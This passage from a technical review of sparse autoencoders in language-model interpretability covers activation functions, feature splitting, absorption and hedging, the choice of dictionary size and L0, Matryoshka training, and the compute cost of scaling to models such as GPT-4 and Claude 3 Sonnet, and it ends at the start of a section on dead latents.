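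*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) limits the total number of active latents across a batch rather than for each token. If a batch contains v₁ + v₂ and a vector of zeros, k = 1 allows two active latents in total, and both can be used to reconstruct v₁ + v₂. On GPT-2 small, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token. The token that marks the beginning of a text carries little information and had very few. BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

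After training, a shared budget would be awkward because a token's latents would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest positive activation over many batches. A threshold is also useful for ordinary TopK, where whether one latent is active depends on all the others. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK autoencoder for GPT-4o with k = 64, and switches to a threshold after training so that latents can be computed independently.

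JumpReLU uses a threshold θ for each latent from the start, leaving pre-activations above θ unchanged and setting the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* combines this with a penalty of λ for each active latent, regardless of how strong it is. With λ = 0.1, leaving out a lone feature of strength a adds a² to the squared error, while including it adds a penalty of 0.1. The latent should therefore be active if a is above about 0.32, and it then keeps its full strength, so the input 2v₁ gives an activation of exactly 2. The L1 penalty would keep even a feature of strength 0.06, but it would reduce every activation by 0.05.

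The thresholds are difficult to learn. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.300 and a pre-activation of 0.5. Moving the threshold to 0.301 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, so this token gives no gradient for the threshold. Across millions of tokens, though, a few pre-activations lie between 0.300 and 0.301, and the move switches the latent off for those. The average loss therefore does have a gradient with respect to θ:

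gradient = (B − λ) × p

Here B is the average amount by which the latent reduces the squared error on tokens right at the threshold, and p measures how many tokens are close to the threshold. If B is less than λ, activating the latent on those tokens adds more to the loss than it removes, so training raises the threshold. If B is greater than λ, training lowers it.

*Jumping Ahead* estimates this gradient from the tokens within a narrow window around the threshold, 0.001 wide in its experiments. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier because it contains fewer tokens, while a wider one makes it more biased because it includes tokens farther from the threshold. Researchers call this kind of substitute gradient a straight-through estimator. The penalty trains only the thresholds, and the other weights are trained on the squared error alone, so the penalty doesn't push them to shrink the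 activations.

Bussmann and colleagues object that getting a particular number of active latents with JumpReLU takes a lot of trial and error with λ. McDougall and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target. They also penalise latents that are active too often. In *Jumping Ahead*, both JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000.

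Gated autoencoders came slightly earlier. One part of the encoder, the gate, turns each latent on or off, and another part estimates its strength. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues apply the L1 penalty only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the strengths. The gate's output passes no gradient back because it is either 0 or 1, so they penalize the gate's positive pre-activations, which change smoothly. To train the gate to detect useful latents, they also require these values to reconstruct the input by themselves, using a copy of the decoder that this task doesn't update. The actual reconstruction uses the estimated strengths.

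The extra reconstruction raises the computation per training step by 50%, so the researchers gave ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. Gated autoencoders still needed only about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Because the two parts of the gated encoder share their directions, a trained gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, though the two types learn their thresholds differently.

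### What researchers use in 2026

JumpReLU and BatchTopK are now the most common activation functions. *Jumping Ahead* compared JumpReLU with gated and TopK autoencoders at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. With the same number of active latents, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than gated autoencoders and at least as accurately as TopK. Randomly chosen latents from all three types were about equally easy to interpret.

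JumpReLU and BatchTopK are closer in performance. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, BatchTopK always had the lower reconstruction error. It also preserved the language model's predictions better on GPT-2 small, but on Gemma 2 2B it did so only at the lowest of three settings for the number of active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites this as a reason not to rank the types of autoencoder by reconstruction error alone.

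Large public collections of autoencoders mostly use JumpReLU. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses two of these collections, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope. Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training to learn concepts at several levels of detail. Llama Scope's autoencoders use JumpReLU, but the *Llama Scope* paper (2024) describes training them with TopK, which again shows that the activation rule can change after training.

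Researchers who train their own autoencoders often choose BatchTopK, as in *Size Doesn't Matter*, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and the baselines in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (all 2026). Some, such as Xiao and Wilson, still use plain TopK. ReLU with an L1 penalty is now used mainly as a baseline, and gated autoencoders seem to have become rare. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues compared their method with six others, including ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, but no gated version.

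### One pass or a search for each input

All these autoencoders compute their latents in one pass, by multiplying the input by a matrix, adding a bias and applying a cut-off. Sparse coding instead keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for the best activations for each input, which is slower but more accurate.

In the three-direction example, the encoder gave (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the input v₁ + v₂. A search can start from these activations and improve them in rounds. In each round, we measure the remaining error along every decoder direction and add a fraction of it to that direction's activation. We then subtract a little for the L1 penalty and set negative values to zero. With λ = 0.1 and a suitable step size, the first two activations rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.675 and 0.73, and approach 0.9, which is 0.1 below the correct value because of shrinkage. If we then keep the same latents active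 and refit them without the penalty, we get the correct answer, (1, 1, 0).

Better encoder weights can't achieve this for every pair of features. For the first latent to measure the strength of v₁ correctly whatever else is present, adding v₁ to the input would have to raise the latent's pre-activation by 1, and adding v₂ or v₃ would have to leave it unchanged. Adding all three would then raise it by 1, which is impossible because v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is zero. We could choose weights so that v₂ has no effect on the first latent, which would fix the input v₁ + v₂. But adding v₃ would then lower the pre-activation by 1, which would cancel the effect of v₁ in the input v₁ + v₃, and the latent would not detect v₁.

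O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, a one-pass encoder of this form cannot recover every combination, even where a search could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder does the heavy computation once, during training, and reuses the result for every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that closing the gap requires an encoder that is expressive enough and trained well enough.

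Researchers accept this loss of accuracy because a one-pass encoder is faster. One search method that O'Neill and colleagues tested took 100 steps for each batch. Each step computes a new reconstruction and measures the error along every decoder direction, which requires two multiplications by a very large matrix. A one-pass encoder needs only one multiplication in total. The difference matters when training uses hundreds of millions of tokens.

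Choi and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 768 dimensions and known features. They kept the dictionaries of trained autoencoders but replaced the encoders' activations with ones found by search. The table shows how well the activations correlated with the true ones.

| Type | True features | Encoder | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
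| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The search worked well for autoencoders with 3,072 features, which had learned nearly all the right directions, but hardly helped those with 12,288, where most of the learned directions were wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat inaccurate encoding as only one of several possible reasons for missing a feature, along with too little relevant training text and a dictionary of the wrong form.

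More accurate activations don't necessarily make latents easier to understand. O'Neill and colleagues trained three versions on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents. One was an ordinary autoencoder, one used the search method, and one used a one-pass encoder with an additional hidden layer, a compromise between a single matrix and a full search. GPT-4o described 500 latents from each version, and another copy of GPT-4o used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and the search method, although the researchers suspect they had not trained the search method well. The version with the additional hidden layer scored highest, at 0.83.

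Bricken and colleagues prefer a simple encoder because a stronger one might find features that the language model itself cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because the activations are themselves the product of many layers of computation. Their scores show that a stronger encoder can produce latents that are easy to describe, but not that the language model can use what it finds.

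Choi and colleagues used a search throughout training, mainly to make separate training runs produce similar dictionaries. They also found that shrinkage can damage the dictionary itself. On Pythia-160M, a version that updated the dictionary using the shrunken latent activations left 9,767 of its 12,288 latents dead and reproduced 69% of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers refitted the active latents without the penalty before each update, no latents were dead and the autoencoder reproduced 92% of the variation.

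On 113 classification tasks, the full method's best latents were about as informative as those of ordinary autoencoders. Its advantage is therefore consistency, but training with it takes more compute. The researchers tested it only on small models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and don't know whether it would work as well on models with billions of parameters.

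## Choosing how many latents to train and how many may be active

The latents an autoencoder learns depend largely on the size of its dictionary and on L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Researchers control L0 through k or λ, depending on the type of autoencoder.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to either number, because it usually keeps falling as they grow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 latents and the largest 98,304, so their expansion factors (latents divided by dimensions) ranged from 1 to 128. The squared error fell with every doubling of the number of latents, from 2.72 to 1.14. Researchers therefore have to examine the latents themselves, which can have several kinds of flaws.

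### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, one broad latent often becomes several narrow ones, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in one of Google DeepMind's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L".

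To detect splitting, they trained a simple classifier to recognise a token's first letter from the activation of the best latent, then from the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03, they counted the letter as split.

Splitting is often harmless, since both "L" latents are easy to find. But it can leave the dictionary without a latent for the broad concept. An autoencoder with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks may have none for punctuation in general, even if the language model represents punctuation as a single feature.

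Absorption is harder to notice. The broad latent remains, but it is inactive on some inputs it appears to cover, because a narrower latent represents them instead. For example, a latent for words that start with L might be active on "lake" and "lemon" but not on "lion", which has its own latent.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" as a unit vector u and "lion" as a perpendicular unit vector v. The activation vector is u for "lake" and u + v for "lion". The dictionary has one latent with direction u, and a "lion" latent whose direction may include some of u. The table shows three ways to reconstruct "lion" perfectly.

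| Direction of the "lion" latent (before rescaling to length 1) | Activation of "starts with L" | Activation of "lion" | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| v + 0.5u | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62λ |
| v + u | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The penalty on "lake" is λ in every case. Moving u into the "lion" latent therefore lowers the loss at every step without making any reconstruction worse, and training ends with a "starts with L" latent that is inactive on "lion". The encoder can keep that latent inactive by measuring the input along u − v, which gives 1 for "lake" and 0 for "lion". TopK has no penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

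Chanin and colleagues found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects tokens that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

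The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction. The model's answer therefore depended on information that the apparent "starts with S" latent did not capture.

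To count such cases, they trained a classifier on the full activation vectors and looked for tokens whose first letter it recognised even though all the latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and had a direction that partly matched the classifier's. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

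These counts are probably too low, because they leave out cases where several latents share the information or where the broad latent is only weakened. On artificial data where the broad feature varied in strength, its latent's activation often dropped from 1.00 to 0.22 instead of switching off. The test also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the information about the first letter to another token.

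Absorption matters most when someone wants to use a latent to flag unwanted behaviour. A latent for deception could look convincing on the examples that activate it most strongly and still miss certain kinds of deception entirely.

### A dictionary that is too small

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different error, called hedging. If a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, it should ideally represent one and leave out the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that training instead produces a latent that mixes the two.

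In one example, an autoencoder has a single latent and the data have two perpendicular features. The broad feature is present alone on 30% of inputs and together with the narrow one on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the broad feature, it misses the narrow one, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the narrow feature lowers the error to 0.07. The reconstruction gets slightly worse when the broad feature is alone, but it improves more when both are present.

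A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, since the tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs as before. A stronger penalty can help if the narrow feature sometimes occurs alone, because a tilted latent would then be active more often. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative component of the missing feature.

Absorption requires one feature to accompany another always or nearly always, but hedging requires only that the two be correlated. Hedging is therefore hard to avoid in language, because most features are correlated with others and even very large dictionaries seem to leave some features out.

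To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption mainly changes the encoder of the broad latent.

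In tests on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. In one case, a single added latent responded to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets. The test takes a lot of compute because it requires further training, and it doesn't measure how much hedging remains in dictionaries with millions of latents.

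### An L0 that is too low or too high

Latents can also mix features even when the dictionary is large enough to give each feature its own latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when L0 is lower than the average number of features present in an input.

Suppose two perpendicular features are both present with strength 1, but only one latent may be active. A latent that points along one feature misses the other, so the squared error is 1. A latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the input perfectly. If the features occur together often enough, the halfway latent's gain on those inputs outweighs its errors on inputs that contain only one of them.

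In a test of this on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, the autoencoder learned all 50 correctly at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the squared error was only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A proof for a simple case with two features shows that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from it will move away.

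Latents can also mix features that are negatively correlated. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely occur together. Steering a model by adding such a latent's direction to its activations would change many things at once.

These results weaken the case for the common practice of comparing types of autoencoder by their error at a given L0. If L0 is too low, the comparison favours the type that mixes features most effectively. Rajamanoharan and colleagues partly rely on this method to compare JumpReLU with TopK.

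An L0 that is too high also leads to mixing, because the autoencoder can then reconstruct its inputs well with wrong directions. But in the artificial data, many latents remained correct at an L0 of 18. Starting too high was also easier to fix than starting too low. The autoencoder still learned the right features when the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

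Nobody knows how many features are present in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look at how much the decoder directions overlap. They average the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of directions. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions will be more similar than they should be. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0.

They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were also most useful for classifying text at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their latents mix features. However, the overlap sometimes stays near its minimum over a wide range of L0 values, so it is more useful for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one. Using it also requires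 training several autoencoders.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to improve while others got worse, probably because all of them share one threshold. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, did better at high L0.

The best L0 also depends on the task. *A is for Absorption* found that latents for a token's first letter in Gemma 2 2B were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The paper cautions against treating these averages as optimal, because the results varied from letter to letter.

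The best L0 (the average number of latents active at once) depends on dictionary size, and a larger dictionary generally needs a higher L0. In a test with 50 artificial features, an autoencoder with 25 latents did best at an L0 of about 7.6, which was the average number of the 25 most common features present at once.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

A small dictionary tends to keep broad concepts, while a large one has room for specific ones. Researchers can train several sizes and compare them, but this is costly. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the small dictionaries inside the large one, like Russian dolls. Their main version has 65,536 latents in a fixed order, and a training step works as follows:

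1. Encode the activation vectors and choose the active latents with BatchTopK, as usual.
2. Reconstruct each vector using only the active latents among the first 2,048, and record the squared error.
3. Add the contributions of the active latents up to number 6,144 and record the error again. Repeat for the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536.
4. Add the five errors together and adjust the weights to lower the total.

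The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they have to be useful on their own. This favours broad, common features. The last latents contribute only to the full reconstruction, so they can specialise.

This changes the calculation for "lion". Suppose the "starts with L" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "lion" latent comes much later. Without absorption, the first reconstruction of u + v is u, and its squared error is 1. With absorption, no early latent is active, so the reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. The extra error occurs in every reconstruction that leaves out the "lion" latent, and it can outweigh the benefit of absorption.

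Bussmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variation in the activations reproduced | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka latents also isolated concepts better, so removing one concept did less damage to others. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description, were about the same. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka autoencoders kept or improved their results on almost all tests, while other types often got worse.

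Training took about 50% longer because of the extra reconstructions. The method also brings back hedging, since the first group of latents is in effect a small dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose giving less weight to the errors of the smaller groups. Hedging adds some of the narrow feature to the broad latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so with the right weights the two roughly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores compared with ordinary autoencoders and standard Matryoshka ones. This weighting didn't remove hedging or absorption, because different features need different weights.

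Matryoshka training is a sensible default for learning both broad and specific latents. But the clearest evidence for it comes from the task of identifying a word's first letter, where every narrow feature belongs to an obvious broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same latents in different training runs or at different values of L0.

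### Whether larger dictionaries come closer to the truth

Leask and colleagues doubt that larger dictionaries gradually reveal the features that the model uses, which might have justified the extra compute needed to train them. They ask whether any dictionary size could give canonical units, a set of latents that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of them can be broken down further.

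Researchers tested whether smaller autoencoders for GPT-2 small were complete by moving latents into them from larger ones. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified a latent as new if its direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding such a latent usually lowered the error. In one autoencoder, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new compared with an autoencoder half its size. One of them responds to "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent.

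Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones can learn combinations of features instead of the separate features. If each input combines one of three colours with one of three shapes, six latents are enough to describe the inputs, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active at a time. Rewarding sparsity favours the nine combinations, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

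To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It expressed each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The basic directions also resembled the latents of small autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2.

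The researchers conclude that no single size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several. Their evidence is strong for the sizes they tested, but the second autoencoder reproduced only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the parts it found do not fully account for the latents. All eight GPT-2 autoencoders also had an L0 between 35 and 44. If that is too low for GPT-2, some of the combinations may come from the choice of L0 rather than the dictionary size.

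Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each of its vectors from a fixed set of atomic features, each with its own direction, with at most K active at once, and that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier example violate the second assumption if two can be active at once, because the three add up to zero.

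They prove three theorems:

- **Uniqueness.** Suppose the inputs cover every combination of K features at a wide enough variety of strengths. Then no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer active features. Any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly needs at least 2K active features for some input.
- **The recovery principle.** A dictionary that is too small for all the features still recovers the most prevalent ones, and recovers more of them as it grows. A feature is certain to appear if it is common enough compared with all the features that would be left over if the dictionary held only the most prevalent ones. The proof requires that L0 be set correctly, that strengths vary smoothly, and that each feature sometimes occur without any given other.
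- **Recovery of hierarchies.** A version of the principle holds for families of one broad "parent" feature and two narrow "child" features. A large enough dictionary has latents that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child, although their directions may differ from the true ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number of features certain to appear grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 100 times larger is certain to contain only about 10 times as many. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more features than the theorems guarantee. The theorems also apply only to dictionaries whose error is close to the best possible, and they don't show that training will find one.

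The researchers tested their predictions by training autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the Llama-based model matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Comparing latents by which inputs activated them instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

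They also found parent features that disappeared and then reappeared. The table shows how often the broadest latent for words starting with "a" was active on inputs with four different beginnings, in three dictionaries for the Google model.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

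Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three features, pet, dog and cat. With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat", and it is active for every pet. With two latents, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three latents, each feature can have its own, so on this view splitting goes away once the dictionary has enough latents.

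However, L0 also rose from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the same L0 as the largest, the parent feature no longer vanished. Splitting in these models may therefore result mainly from setting L0 too low, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's findings.

The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Leask and colleagues also found many latents in large dictionaries that closely resembled those in smaller ones, and a persistence rate of 70% means that 30% of directions are missing from at least one larger dictionary. Size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the largest GPT-2 dictionary had a higher expansion factor than the largest ones for the embedding models. The kind of model may matter more, since a text-embedding model summarises a whole text in one vector, whereas the residual stream has a vector for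 every token. Peng and colleagues didn't test a language model's residual stream and name it as a natural next step. A fair test would have to vary L0 as well as the number of latents. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to use a larger dictionary to look for rarer features, but not to assume that its latents are the model's basic units.

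## Scaling to large models

When researchers call sparse autoencoders "scalable", they may mean that the method works on larger language models, that a dictionary can have many more latents, or that neither kind of growth requires much more human work. The method works well on larger models, but training enough latents to cover rare concepts is harder, and making sense of millions of latents is harder still.

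### What makes large models manageable

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels because it trains on the activation vectors that the language model produces as it processes ordinary text. Training a classifier to detect deception, by contrast, requires collecting examples of deceptive and honest text, and each further concept requires a new set of examples.

The language model stays frozen, so researchers only need its forward pass, the computation that turns text into activations. They can skip the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation because it works out how every weight affects the loss. They can also stop the forward pass at the chosen layer. This saves about half of the work at a middle layer, but only a sixth at the layer Gao and colleagues used in GPT-4, which is five sixths of the way through the model.

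Training an autoencoder sometimes requires gradients from the model's later layers. McDougall and colleagues needed them, for example, when they gave a few of their autoencoders a short extra round of training to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

The work also divides well between machines. Different machines can run the model on different texts, and dictionaries for different layers can train independently. If one dictionary is too large for a single chip, each chip can hold some of the latents. Gao and colleagues split their largest dictionary into 512 parts. TopK keeps the highest activations in the whole dictionary, so the chips still had to exchange and compare the top candidates from each part. The researchers also used batches of 131,072 tokens instead of the usual 2,000 to 4,000, which reduced the share of time spent on communication.

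An autoencoder's size depends on the width of the residual stream, which grows much more slowly than the model. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that the stream has 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3.5-2B and 5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model has about 13 times as many weights, but each latent needs only 2.5 times as many. A larger model may also need more latents. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more total latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

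### The cost of a training run

We can estimate the cost of training from the sizes of the two matrices. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with d × m entries takes d × m multiplications and about as many additions, or 2dm operations. For each token, training does this six times:

- The encoder and the decoder each multiply once in the forward pass, for 4dm operations.
- In the autoencoder's own backward pass, each matrix needs one multiplication to find how its weights should change and another to pass the gradient back to its input. This adds 8dm.

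The total for T tokens is therefore about

12 × d × m × T

This estimate is slightly too high for an autoencoder on a frozen model, which doesn't need the gradient with respect to the activation vector. But it matches the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, since the autoencoder has 2dm weights.

For Gemma-2-2B, d is 2,304. With 73,728 latents (an expansion factor of 32) and 500 million tokens, the estimate is

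12 × 2,304 × 73,728 × 500,000,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations

The language model's forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token. Gemma-2-2B has about 2 billion weights in its layers, and a run that stops halfway uses about 1 billion of them. Collecting the activations therefore adds another 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as training the autoencoder.

A run of this size reportedly takes about 12 hours on one A100, an Nvidia chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations would take 1.8 hours, so the run achieved about 15% of the chip's peak. The chip probably spent much of the remaining time moving data in and out of memory. Even so, a university group can easily afford 12 hours on one chip.

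Most of the multiplications can also be avoided. If only 100 of 73,728 latents are active on a token, the decoder needs only those 100 directions, and only those latents receive a gradient. The encoder's forward pass still has to compute every latent. This takes 2dm of the 12dm operations, so skipping the inactive latents everywhere else can reduce the operations in training by up to a factor of six. Gao and colleagues wrote special code to do this, and found that at their largest sizes a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

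When dictionaries cover every layer, training them can take more compute than running the model to collect activations. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and the Qwen Team trained dictionaries with about 82,000 latents on each. According to Alibaba Cloud, the training text was 0.5 billion tokens. By the formula, training one set of 64 dictionaries takes 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about six times as many as one forward pass over the same text, which can supply activations for all the layers. Training a model with 27 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take about 1,000 times as many operations as training the dictionaries, and large models are usually trained on more than a trillion tokens.

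Training more dictionaries on more text takes more compute. Google DeepMind used about 15% as much compute for the first Gemma Scope as for training Gemma 2 9B. It trained each dictionary on at least 4 billion tokens, with several dictionaries at different values of L0 for each location in the model.

### Scaling laws and the large runs of 2024

The 2023 papers that established the method used only small models, so in early 2024 it was unclear whether the method would work on large commercial ones. Two groups then scaled it up within a few weeks of each other. Both began with small runs to find scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how the error falls as dictionary size or compute increases.

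Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet with different numbers of latents and training steps. With the best split of compute between the two, the loss fell roughly as a power law of compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. As compute grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these results to choose the number of steps for their largest run.

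Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error that remains after training to convergence, with n latents of which k are active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The error is the share of the variation in GPT-4's activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n, so it sets a floor. Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

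| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger removes about half of the error above the floor with 32 active latents, and about two thirds with 128 active latents. The floor's exact level is uncertain, since Gao and colleagues also fit error against compute, and that fit puts the floor at 9%. They suggest the floor may come from noise or from structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

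But a lower error doesn't make the latents more informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with a latent pointing in every possible direction would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent, yet reveal nothing about the model. The scaling laws are useful for planning a run, but they don't show that a larger dictionary finds more of the model's features.

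The largest GPT-4 autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens, in passages of 64 tokens. By the formula, an autoencoder of this size would explain 70% of the variance with 32 active latents and 77% with 128. These figures are somewhat too high for the actual run, because the researchers lacked the compute to train the autoencoder to convergence. About 7% of its latents were dead.

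Replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A common alternative measure compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

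Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The main difference was in the share of dead latents:

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

Between the last two runs, the dictionary grew eightfold, but the number of live latents grew only about fourfold. Nearly two thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead.

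These runs showed that the method can extract interpretable latents from a large commercial model. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and one responded to many kinds of errors in computer code. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations.

### Dead latents

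A latent dies when its pre-activation no longer exceeds the cut-off on any token. It then gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so training doesn't reactivate it.

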